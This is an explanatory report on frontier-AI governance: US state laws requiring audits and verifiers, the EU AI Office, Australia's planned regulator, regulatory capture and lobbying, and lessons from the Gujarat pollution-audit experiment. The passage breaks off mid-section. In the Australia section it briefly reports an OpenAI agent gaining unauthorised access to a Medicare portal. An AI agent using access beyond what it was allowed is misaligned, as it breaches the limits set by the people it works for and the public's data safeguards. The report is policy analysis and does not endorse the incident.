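By mid-2026, California's legislature had considered several bills that would have made AI audits compulsory, but it had enacted none of those requirements. Business groups argued, credibly, that AI auditing barely existed as a profession, with no agreed methods, no licences and no penalties for bad work. But few people will train as AI auditors, and few firms will invest in methods, until companies are required to buy audits.

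California tried to break this circle by regulating auditors first. Newsom signed SB 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two levels of auditor. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register with California's Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the matter at the client within the past 12 months, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. Auditors with more expertise can apply to become independent verification organisations, which must report yearly on their methods and on funding that might affect their independence.

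Neither law requires developers to buy an audit, but SB 813 gives them an incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, a court may treat the company's having had an audit as relevant, though not conclusive. This could encourage careful companies to hire auditors, but it could also lead careless ones to look for a lenient auditor, so the rules on independence are important. Auditors have an interest in pleasing clients who can replace them the next year, and the law leaves officials to decide when that interest goes too far.

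Both bills changed considerably before becoming law. FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* records that a Senate committee held the registration bill in August 2025, a year before it became law. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field AI affects. The version Newsom signed puts the Government Operations Agency in charge and has working groups help identify standards, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. That seems more practical, but it leaves no dedicated body to defend the auditors' rules if a future governor loses interest.

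Newsom's September order brought some deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, and it is meant to open the registry that year instead of by 2029. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system where more audits are required or expected. If she is right, the agency will have had time to remove bad auditors before companies depend on their work.

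### New York trades penalties for an office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, it barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendment brought the text close to California's law, removed the ban on releasing risky models, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law also lacks the annual third-party audit that Bommasani and colleagues describe in the New York proposals of mid-2025.

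However, New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Hochul agreed to create an office whose main job is to oversee frontier developers, which SB 53 does not do. It is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT. Regulators with their own staff can ask follow-up questions and notice when two companies describe the same danger differently, which an emergency-services department has less time to do. An office may also outlast its first rules. New York gave up real deterrence in exchange, but that may have been reasonable for someone who expects the rules to get stricter later.

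In November 2026 New York opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The Paypers reports that the state may take action against companies that don't register, though a spokesperson declined to explain how.

Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. It will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. It has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times CAISI's annual budget. The donors' identities matter because a centre that needs a second donation from the industry would depend on the companies it evaluates. The duties The Paypers lists don't include handing over a model for testing, so the centre may have to rely on developers to grant access voluntarily, as Britain's institute does.

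Enforcement falls to another office, the attorney general's. PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* describes the unit that Attorney General Letitia James created to lead it, called AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET). New York's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a future governor who wanted to please the industry could deprive DIGIT of staff but could not call off a lawsuit. But the division also means that if DIGIT's specialists find a company's framework suspicious and ASSET's lawyers don't understand why, the company escapes enforcement.

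### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's law but restores the compulsory audit. Large developers will need one every year from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. It must report any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

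This audit checks whether a company keeps its own commitments, which OpenAI's embedded assessors don't do. It can show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it won't necessarily show whether the tests it did run were any good. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Anthropic had already promised a similar yearly check, so for Anthropic the law mostly made an existing promise harder to withdraw.

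| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
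| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Register with the state; publish a safety framework and reports on models | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | Similar to California's duty |
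| Enforcer and penalty | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general's ASSET unit, with DIGIT overseeing developers; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general and emergency-management agency may read the audit reports |

A developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois will probably build one system around the toughest rule of each kind. It would report serious incidents to New York within 72 hours, so it could hardly wait the full 15 days that California allows. Illinois's auditors will examine practices that the company uses everywhere. Unless Congress overrides their laws, the states can therefore raise standards for one another without coordinating.

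### Europe's AI Office

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the first draft barely covered general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted to add binding rules for them. Late in 2023 the French, German and Italian governments argued that companies should govern such models through codes of conduct instead. The compromise reached that December put legal duties on developers, with more for models that pose "systemic risk", and provided for a code of practice that would spell out how to meet those duties. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

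The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 to implement the EU's AI Act, which came into force that August. Because the Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, it has the Commission's legal authority, but it also answers to commissioners who have to consider trade with the United States.

Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups commented on three drafts before the final text appeared in July 2025. The model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Campaigners complained that this gave the companies more influence than anyone else. The complaint is fair, but the drafters needed to know how developers test and secure their models, and few people outside the companies could tell them.

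Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. Those that sign get a recognised way to show that they comply, and those that refuse have to convince the Office by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Making the code voluntary seems to have done less harm than one might fear, because Meta still has the same legal duties and will probably face more questions.

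The duties began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

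Public evidence that the Office has used its stronger powers is hard to find. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that would survive in court, and companies may be answering its questions in private. So far, the power to withdraw a model probably affects developers mainly through whether they expect the Office to use it. Developers will take that power seriously if the Office asks difficult questions early and visibly follows up on them.

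### Australia promises a regulator

Australia's government reached the announcement stage much faster. In September 2026 the public learned that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health-insurance scheme. The information it reached was not sensitive personal data. The government ordered a review, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he would accept every recommendation.

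*Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties". Companies will have to tell the government about security incidents and let independent evaluators examine their models. The review also proposed making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, which would go further than any of the three American state laws.

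The government is still writing the legislation, however, so the regulator has no staff or powers yet. It will also have to regulate companies whose engineers, chips and records are mostly in other countries. Australia can fine a foreign company that sells there, but it needs the company's cooperation or an American regulator's help to inspect a training run in California.

### Why Washington has no regulator

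The United States has no national regulator for frontier AI. For much of 2025, Congress was more interested in overriding state AI laws, known as federal pre-emption, than in regulating AI itself. In June 2025, as Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* noted, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

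The ban failed partly because it would have abolished state rules without replacing them, and members of Congress who might accept one national standard didn't want to leave a gap. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill to fill that gap, called the Great American AI Act. Under the bill, CAISI would license independent verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. CAISI could pass serious findings to the attorney general.

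Trahan and Obernolte also worked together on a bill called the FRONTIER Act, but in November they seemed to disagree over pre-emption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was revising the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the bill gave companies seven days to report an incident, Trahan's version would replace California's 15-day deadline but let New York keep its 72-hour one. Full pre-emption would override New York's deadline too. Companies that want a single national rule would gain much less from Trahan's version, so the industry would have less reason to support a federal law.

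The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why a strong law still won't be easy to pass. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat votes in favour, four Republicans must join them, which he thinks is feasible. But Trump can veto the bill. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators (a quarter of them) and up to 31 Republican representatives (nearly a fifth).

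Some measures might win a supermajority. Wiblin suggests requiring companies to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, and perhaps protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports to Congress. He doubts that a law strong enough to slow development could win one without another shocking incident.

Congress can also attach provisions to bills that the president would be reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill or the budget. This is the most promising way to give CAISI more money, since it needs only a line in a spending bill and no new legal theory. The president can still veto such a bill, as Trump did with the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress then had to override him. Legislators also want to use the same few bills for many other causes. In late 2026, for example, both parties' leaders in the House supported using the defence bill to restrict chip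 exports to China, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

The Senate can refuse to confirm officials, but this gives it only an occasional say over AI policy. Investigations may matter more. A congressional committee can subpoena documents and sworn testimony without the president's signature, and a subpoena is one of the few ways an outsider can obtain a company's internal records of disputes over a launch. Companies can delay and dispute subpoenas, though, and members of Congress may be more interested in arguing on television than in reading test logs carefully.

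Even among those who want a law, some have to give up jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. A new federal regulator would raise the same problem within the executive branch, where the NSA, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the new Super Intelligence Force already have some part in AI policy.

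### What the laws that passed have in common

The three state laws all build on something the leading developers already did. SB 53's opening findings note that the major companies had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some reported too little. A legislator could tell colleagues that the bill only required companies that had fallen behind to match the leading ones. Illinois's audit requirement also fits this pattern, given Anthropic's earlier promise. The laws also spare small companies most of the burden.

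SB 1047 failed even though it had some of these features. It too covered only large models and relied on written safety plans, and Musk endorsed it, so sparing small companies and winning one developer's support are not enough to get a bill enacted. SB 1047 differed from SB 53 mainly in the burdens it could place on a company that had completed the required paperwork. It would have banned risky releases, created new liability and required a shut-off capability. Newsom signed SB 53, which had none of these provisions. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on risky releases, but the version Hochul accepted omitted it.

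In both states, the legislature was willing to go further than the governor, which suggests that the governor, who held the veto, decided how strong the law would be. Governors have particular reason to worry about losing companies and tax revenue, and both of these governors also had national attention to consider. The president has a veto too and is less sympathetic than either governor, which helps explain why even the modest ideas in Obernolte and Trahan's draft have not become law. A campaign that persuades ten more legislators may achieve little if it doesn't also persuade the governor or president.

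The European law is the main exception to the pattern, because it gives officials the power to withdraw a model. The EU is used to regulating products this way, and it has few frontier developers of its own to protect. France wanted softer rules in 2023 partly on behalf of Mistral, the best known of them. So many frontier developers are based in California that it has more power over them than any other American state, but also more to lose by using it.

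Six or seven cases are too few to separate these explanations properly, especially since many of the laws copied one another. AB 1405 stalled in 2025 and passed in 2026 after a summer of security incidents, but it had also been rewritten in between, so the incidents may not fully explain why it passed. The Australian bill should be more informative, because Australia has no leading frontier developer at home and its prime minister has already accepted compulsory evaluation and a new criminal offence. If he keeps both in the final bill, the weakness of the American state laws will look more like a result of where the companies are. If he drops them under pressure from foreign companies or Washington, then the lack of a domestic industry to protect is evidently not enough to produce a strong law.

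## How do companies influence those who check them?

OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, and California's governor vetoed it. The veto alone doesn't prove regulatory capture, though critics often use that term for such outcomes. A governor who sides with an industry may have heard a good argument from it, feared for the state's jobs, or held the same view all along.

### Stigler's argument and a test for capture

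The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of how industries influence regulation in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Governments can do things for an industry that it can't do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors, and politicians need votes and money. Stigler therefore treated regulation as something politicians supply and organised groups bid for, and he asked which groups would bid the most.

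Suppose a weak safety rule saves five developers $200 million a year and costs 100 million members of the public $3 each. The public loses $300 million, which is more than the developers gain. But each developer gains $40 million, so it will pay for lobbyists, lawyers and research that supports its position. Hardly anyone will spend an afternoon campaigning to save $3, especially since most of the benefit of a successful campaign would go to people who did nothing. Legislators hear mainly from the five developers and adopt the weak rule.

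Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He was thinking of strict rules that shut out newcomers. Later scholars added that an industry can also weaken the rules that apply to it. Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, calls this corrosive capture. Stigler's reasoning explains why an industry starts with an advantage, but not why industries sometimes lose, as they did when the EU gave officials the power to withdraw a model.

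Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought that people were too quick to see capture in any policy they disliked. In their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, they ask the accuser to do three things:

- say what the public interest required, in terms that someone else could dispute with evidence;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry deliberately worked for this change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

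Regulatory capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, and weak when the regulation still does some good but less than it should.

California's SB 53 is a good case for the test. The governor's own experts had recommended that outsiders assess risks, which is a reasonable statement of the public interest. Legislators then dropped the yearly outside audit from the bill while business groups were arguing against compulsory audits. Proving capture would require showing who asked for the deletion and that legislators agreed because of the request. They may instead have believed that there were too few competent auditors. It is reasonable to suspect weak capture, but the public record doesn't prove it.

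### What seventeen interviews found

Most of this influence happens in private, so researchers have to ask people who see it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other policy experts. They showed interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

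| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic research | 10 | Funding university labs, or lending them computing power they can't afford |
| Managing information | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
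| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund candidates who share its views on regulation |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 | Slowing down the bodies that write technical standards |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 | Many companies commenting on one government document |

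Companies set the agenda when they influence which questions officials consider before anyone drafts a law. Some interviewees worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments of 2023 would do this. State law has since moved in that direction, with California, New York and Illinois all requiring developers to publish the kind of framework that developers had invented. Wei and colleagues caution that such influence isn't always harmful. Without the companies' example, the three states might have passed better laws or none.

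Companies can also steer a discussion towards technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows far better than any critic. Civil society groups that could contribute to a debate about acceptable risk have little to say about how to score a benchmark.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

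These interviews took place in January and February 2024, when none of the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI, so they contain little about how companies treat an active regulator. The sample was not random, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops such models. Showing interviewees a list of channels may also have led them to name some they would not have mentioned otherwise. The most important limitation is that the counts show how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the study is useful evidence that companies act deliberately, but not that they caused a particular result.

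The interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it oversees. Several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, worked for the US government's testing institute and then joined the OpenAI foundation's board. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may treat it leniently, but Christiano's expertise also makes him useful to a safety committee. A long ban on such moves would protect officials' independence but leave government and the companies with fewer people who understand the models.

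### Lobbying and campaign money

The number of US lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. One interviewee said that 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held about AI that year were with companies.

Lobbying spending continued to rise in 2025. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter, while Nvidia's spending rose to $1.9 million from $80,000 a year earlier. Anthropic spent $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, both company records. OpenAI's total is about $10,000 a day, which is trivial relative to its revenue. Spending alone also doesn't show what a company wanted. For example, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the same quarter that it outspent OpenAI.

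Campaign committees raise much larger sums. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an American election if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it considers excessive regulation of AI. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

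Two of the expected targets were Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Both ran for the US House in safe Democratic seats. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, which was probably the fastest start by any House candidate, according to Transformer. Supporters on the forum LessWrong urged one another to give, and many said they had given the legal maximum of about $7,000.

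Some donors who care about AI safety are wealthy and strongly committed, partly because they joined the AI industry early. They behave more like one of Stigler's concentrated interests than like the voters he would have expected to be too scattered to organise. They are still at a disadvantage, because it would take more than 14,000 people giving $7,000 each to match $100 million.

Neither race is a good test of how much the money can affect an election. Bores faced a protégé of the retiring congressman, Wiener announced his campaign in Nancy Pelosi's district before she had said whether she would retire, and voters in both districts cared about many issues besides AI. It matters more whether other legislators became afraid to regulate. State legislators apparently didn't, since Illinois required audits and California began to license auditors after Leading the Future had started. OpenAI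 supported these laws while its president was helping to fund the committee. Wei and colleagues had already noted that many companies support regulation much more in public than in private.

### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

Many critics of AI regulation make the opposite charge, that safety rules themselves result from capture. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases its version on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". American Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The theory applies even if the two groups don't conspire and the Baptists are sincere.

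On this view, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, who support regulation on principle, and the largest developers are the bootleggers, who profit from it. Competition gives these developers a motive to support costly rules, which would hurt smaller rivals more. Prices for AI models of a given quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who don't understand a fast-changing technology ask for help from people who do, most of whom work for the dominant companies.

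The laws in force don't fit well with the charge that safety rules protect large developers from smaller competitors. In California, New York and Illinois, the main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the paperwork, tests and audit cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, and one with just over $500 million would spend about 1%. A start-up with $50 million would be exempt, which would give it a small advantage over both. One expert told Wei and colleagues that barriers to entry are irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

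The charge is stronger for a company just above the threshold, which bears a hundred times the relative burden of the largest one. Legislators could also lower the threshold later, once a large compliance industry exists and wants more clients. The EU is already a partial exception, because it presumes systemic risk from computing power alone, whatever the developer's revenue. But a smaller company sought special treatment there. Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who became a co-founder of Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from the AI Act's requirements.

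Large companies can gain a subtler advantage from a law that requires what they already do. A former congressional staffer suggested that they want their existing practices written into law so that competitors must spend as much as they do. Anthropic's support for the Illinois audit fits this account, since the company had already promised a similar check. But the competitors that would have to catch up are mainly other large companies, such as xAI and Meta, and the public benefits if they do. Before calling this capture, Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the rule is worse for the public than what legislators would otherwise have passed.

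Companies allege capture for their own reasons too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations and list Andreessen Horowitz as an example.

### Who pays the outside evaluators?

Companies can influence private evaluators as well as officials, and often more cheaply. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong under the White House Accord, which doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. A developer hires a firm to assess its safety controls, and the firm agrees to a narrow scope, omits the largest risks and writes a favourable report. Customers then take the report as a judgment on the whole system. Desai's company sells such assessments, so it would gain from rules that exclude less qualified competitors, but she describes the Accord's omissions accurately.

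Evaluators that refuse developers' money need other funding. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. According to Fortune (2026), its funders include foundations, investors, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Another funder is the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in companies needing audits. This money makes AVERI less dependent on any one developer, but it doesn't give auditors access to the companies. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying of the companies, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts."

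In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. OpenAI signed agreements with its four embedded assessors two months later. Under the Transluce terms described in the first section, Transluce pays its own staff and controls its conclusions, while OpenAI pays for computing power, decides on access and can keep results about internal-only models private. OpenAI therefore has no general veto over the report, but it can block a public warning before a launch, when the warning would be most useful. Its right to approve the evaluator's staff reasonably protects against spies and leaks, but OpenAI could use it to exclude a known critic without giving the real reason.

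Embedding can also make evaluators socially reluctant to criticize a company. Wei and colleagues describe auditors who go to the same events as the people they assess and gradually come to share their assumptions. Someone who eats lunch with OpenAI's researchers for four months, as Apollo's team could have done, will learn things that no document contains, but may also find it harder to write that those researchers missed something obvious. An evaluator who hopes for a second agreement has a further reason to soften criticism.

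Anthropic's current policy addresses part of this problem by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers, which takes some of the choice away from management. If Anthropic applied the same rule to its embedded evaluators, they would have less reason to please the executives whose models they examine.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who hires the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, certain polluting factories there needed a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, selected at random.

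Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years running, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports. Yet factories could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

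| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
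| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the ordinary audit system, suspiciously many readings fell just below the legal limit. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but ordinary audits led to citations for only 7%.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at factories they were randomly assigned to than at factories that had hired them. So the firms' different incentives explain the results, rather than better auditors joining the reformed system.

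The reform combined several changes, and Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. In the second year, auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, with the most accurate half paid 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Reported pollution rose sharply as soon as the bonus began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

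Six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed factories was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings were spread). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because factories cleaned up when an honest report could lead to a serious penalty, and the regulator mostly reserved serious penalties for extreme pollution. It threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

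Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment mandatory, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### How far Gujarat's lesson carries over to AI

AI auditors face almost the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. California's new rules require auditors to register, avoid checking their own work and keep their reports, and Illinois requires them to disclose conflicts. These rules are sensible, but like the ones that failed in Gujarat, they still let the company being audited choose and pay its auditor.

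Auditors' tests of AI models could be easier to check than their tests of factory emissions, which change from day to day. A developer can save a copy of a model, and a second team can run the same test on it a month later. A government institute could repeat a random fifth of the tests this way. Checking an audit of how executives handled a warning would be harder, because the checker would need the same records and interviews.

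A bonus for accuracy is riskier. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same chemicals with the same equipment, so a large difference probably meant that the auditor had been careless or dishonest. In AI, the auditor may find a dangerous ability that the checker missed, and would then lose a bonus that depended on agreeing with the checker. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person paying for the audit secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. A checker could plant a hidden fault in a copy of a model and pay auditors who find it, without penalizing those who also report other faults.

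Random assignment is also harder in such a small market. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for deception, and those that can may know little about biology. A new auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients, so a frontier developer might keep an assigned auditor for three years. The developer could be allowed to reject one candidate on security grounds, but no more, so that it couldn't choose its own auditor.

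A common pool would be the simplest part to copy, because it needs no new science and developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue. But the results on pollution suggest that more honest reports won't change much if they have no consequences. The Accord has no penalties, and California's maximum fine is tiny for a large developer. Customers, investors and insurers may react to a bad audit, but only if they are allowed to read it.

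### Who should choose the verifier?

The argument over choosing auditors has become urgent because several legislatures are considering licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers against goals set by the state. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire them. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law to pilot up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them.

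In the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would usually select and pay these verifiers. It accepts that private experts may understand the technology better than an agency does, but warns that their financial incentives could conflict with high safety standards. Supporters expect competition between verifiers to improve their methods, but it could also make them more eager to please developers. If one verifier would delay a launch by two months and another would approve it in a week, a developer in a hurry will choose the second, and the stricter verifier will learn from losing the contract to be more lenient.

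The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance, which would make insurers risk their own capital on their assessment of a developer. An insurer that misjudges a model has to pay the victims, whereas a verifier that wrongly approves one may lose a client or a licence. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs her house also protects her neighbours' houses, but she has little financial reason to consider that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street has a financial reason to protect every house, so it may pay for precautions that no single owner would.

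CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see whether a client's claimed safeguards exist. Cyberattack insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned only to price the risk, not to get clients to reduce it. The worst AI disasters would also exceed any realistic policy. If a model caused $200 billion in damage and the policy covered $1 billion, the insurer would bear half a percent of the loss. It would therefore have good reason to prevent ordinary accidents but much less reason to worry about the catastrophes that safety institutions mainly exist to prevent.

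Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that their model truly separates powers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the company builds the system, the government sets the standard, and a third party does the testing. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, takes no corporate donations, according to its copy of Axios' *Bill spotlight*. A Fathom staff member argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that current state laws leave developers to evaluate their own work, whereas licensed verifiers would test the product itself, like a car in a crash test. Freedman and Hadfield (Fortune, 2026) note that a public company doesn't decide whether its own accounts deserve a clean audit.

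That last comparison also supports their critics, because public companies hire and pay their own auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress put American auditors under a new oversight body. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt their proposal. The oversight body shows that regulators can supervise auditors whom companies choose, but Duflo and colleagues still count financial auditing among the markets with this conflict of interest.

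In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball defends private governance by arguing that a single government regulator would itself be a target for capture, and not only by AI companies. AI might threaten the incomes of doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies, and any of them could press the regulator to hold AI back. The R Street Institute adds that verifiers who give bad assurances should lose credibility and customers. This works best when failures are frequent and visible. A verifier that approves models with a 1% yearly chance of disaster will probably go decades without one.

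These replies make a good case for preferring verifiers to self-assessment, and a debatable one for preferring them to a central regulator. They give no reason for letting the developer choose its verifier. A licensing agency could assign private verifiers and pay them from a common pool, which would keep the expertise that Fathom and Ball value and remove the conflict of interest that the Institute for Law and AI objects to. Developers could no longer reward verifiers that have better methods, but the agency could, by giving more assignments to those that find the planted faults.

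## What kinds of pressure have worked?

Developers that choose and pay their own auditors are unlikely to give up that right just because somebody has designed a fairer system. Someone has to push them to do it, or push legislators to require it. Employees, campaigners and litigants have all tried, and companies have sometimes changed course afterwards. But a company may have had other reasons to change, so judging whether pressure worked requires knowing what people demanded, what happened next, and what else could explain the change.

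### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest success was over a contract that OpenAI wanted Daniel Kokotajlo to sign when he left in 2024, promising never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing. Vox covered the agreements in mid-May, and OpenAI backed down within days.

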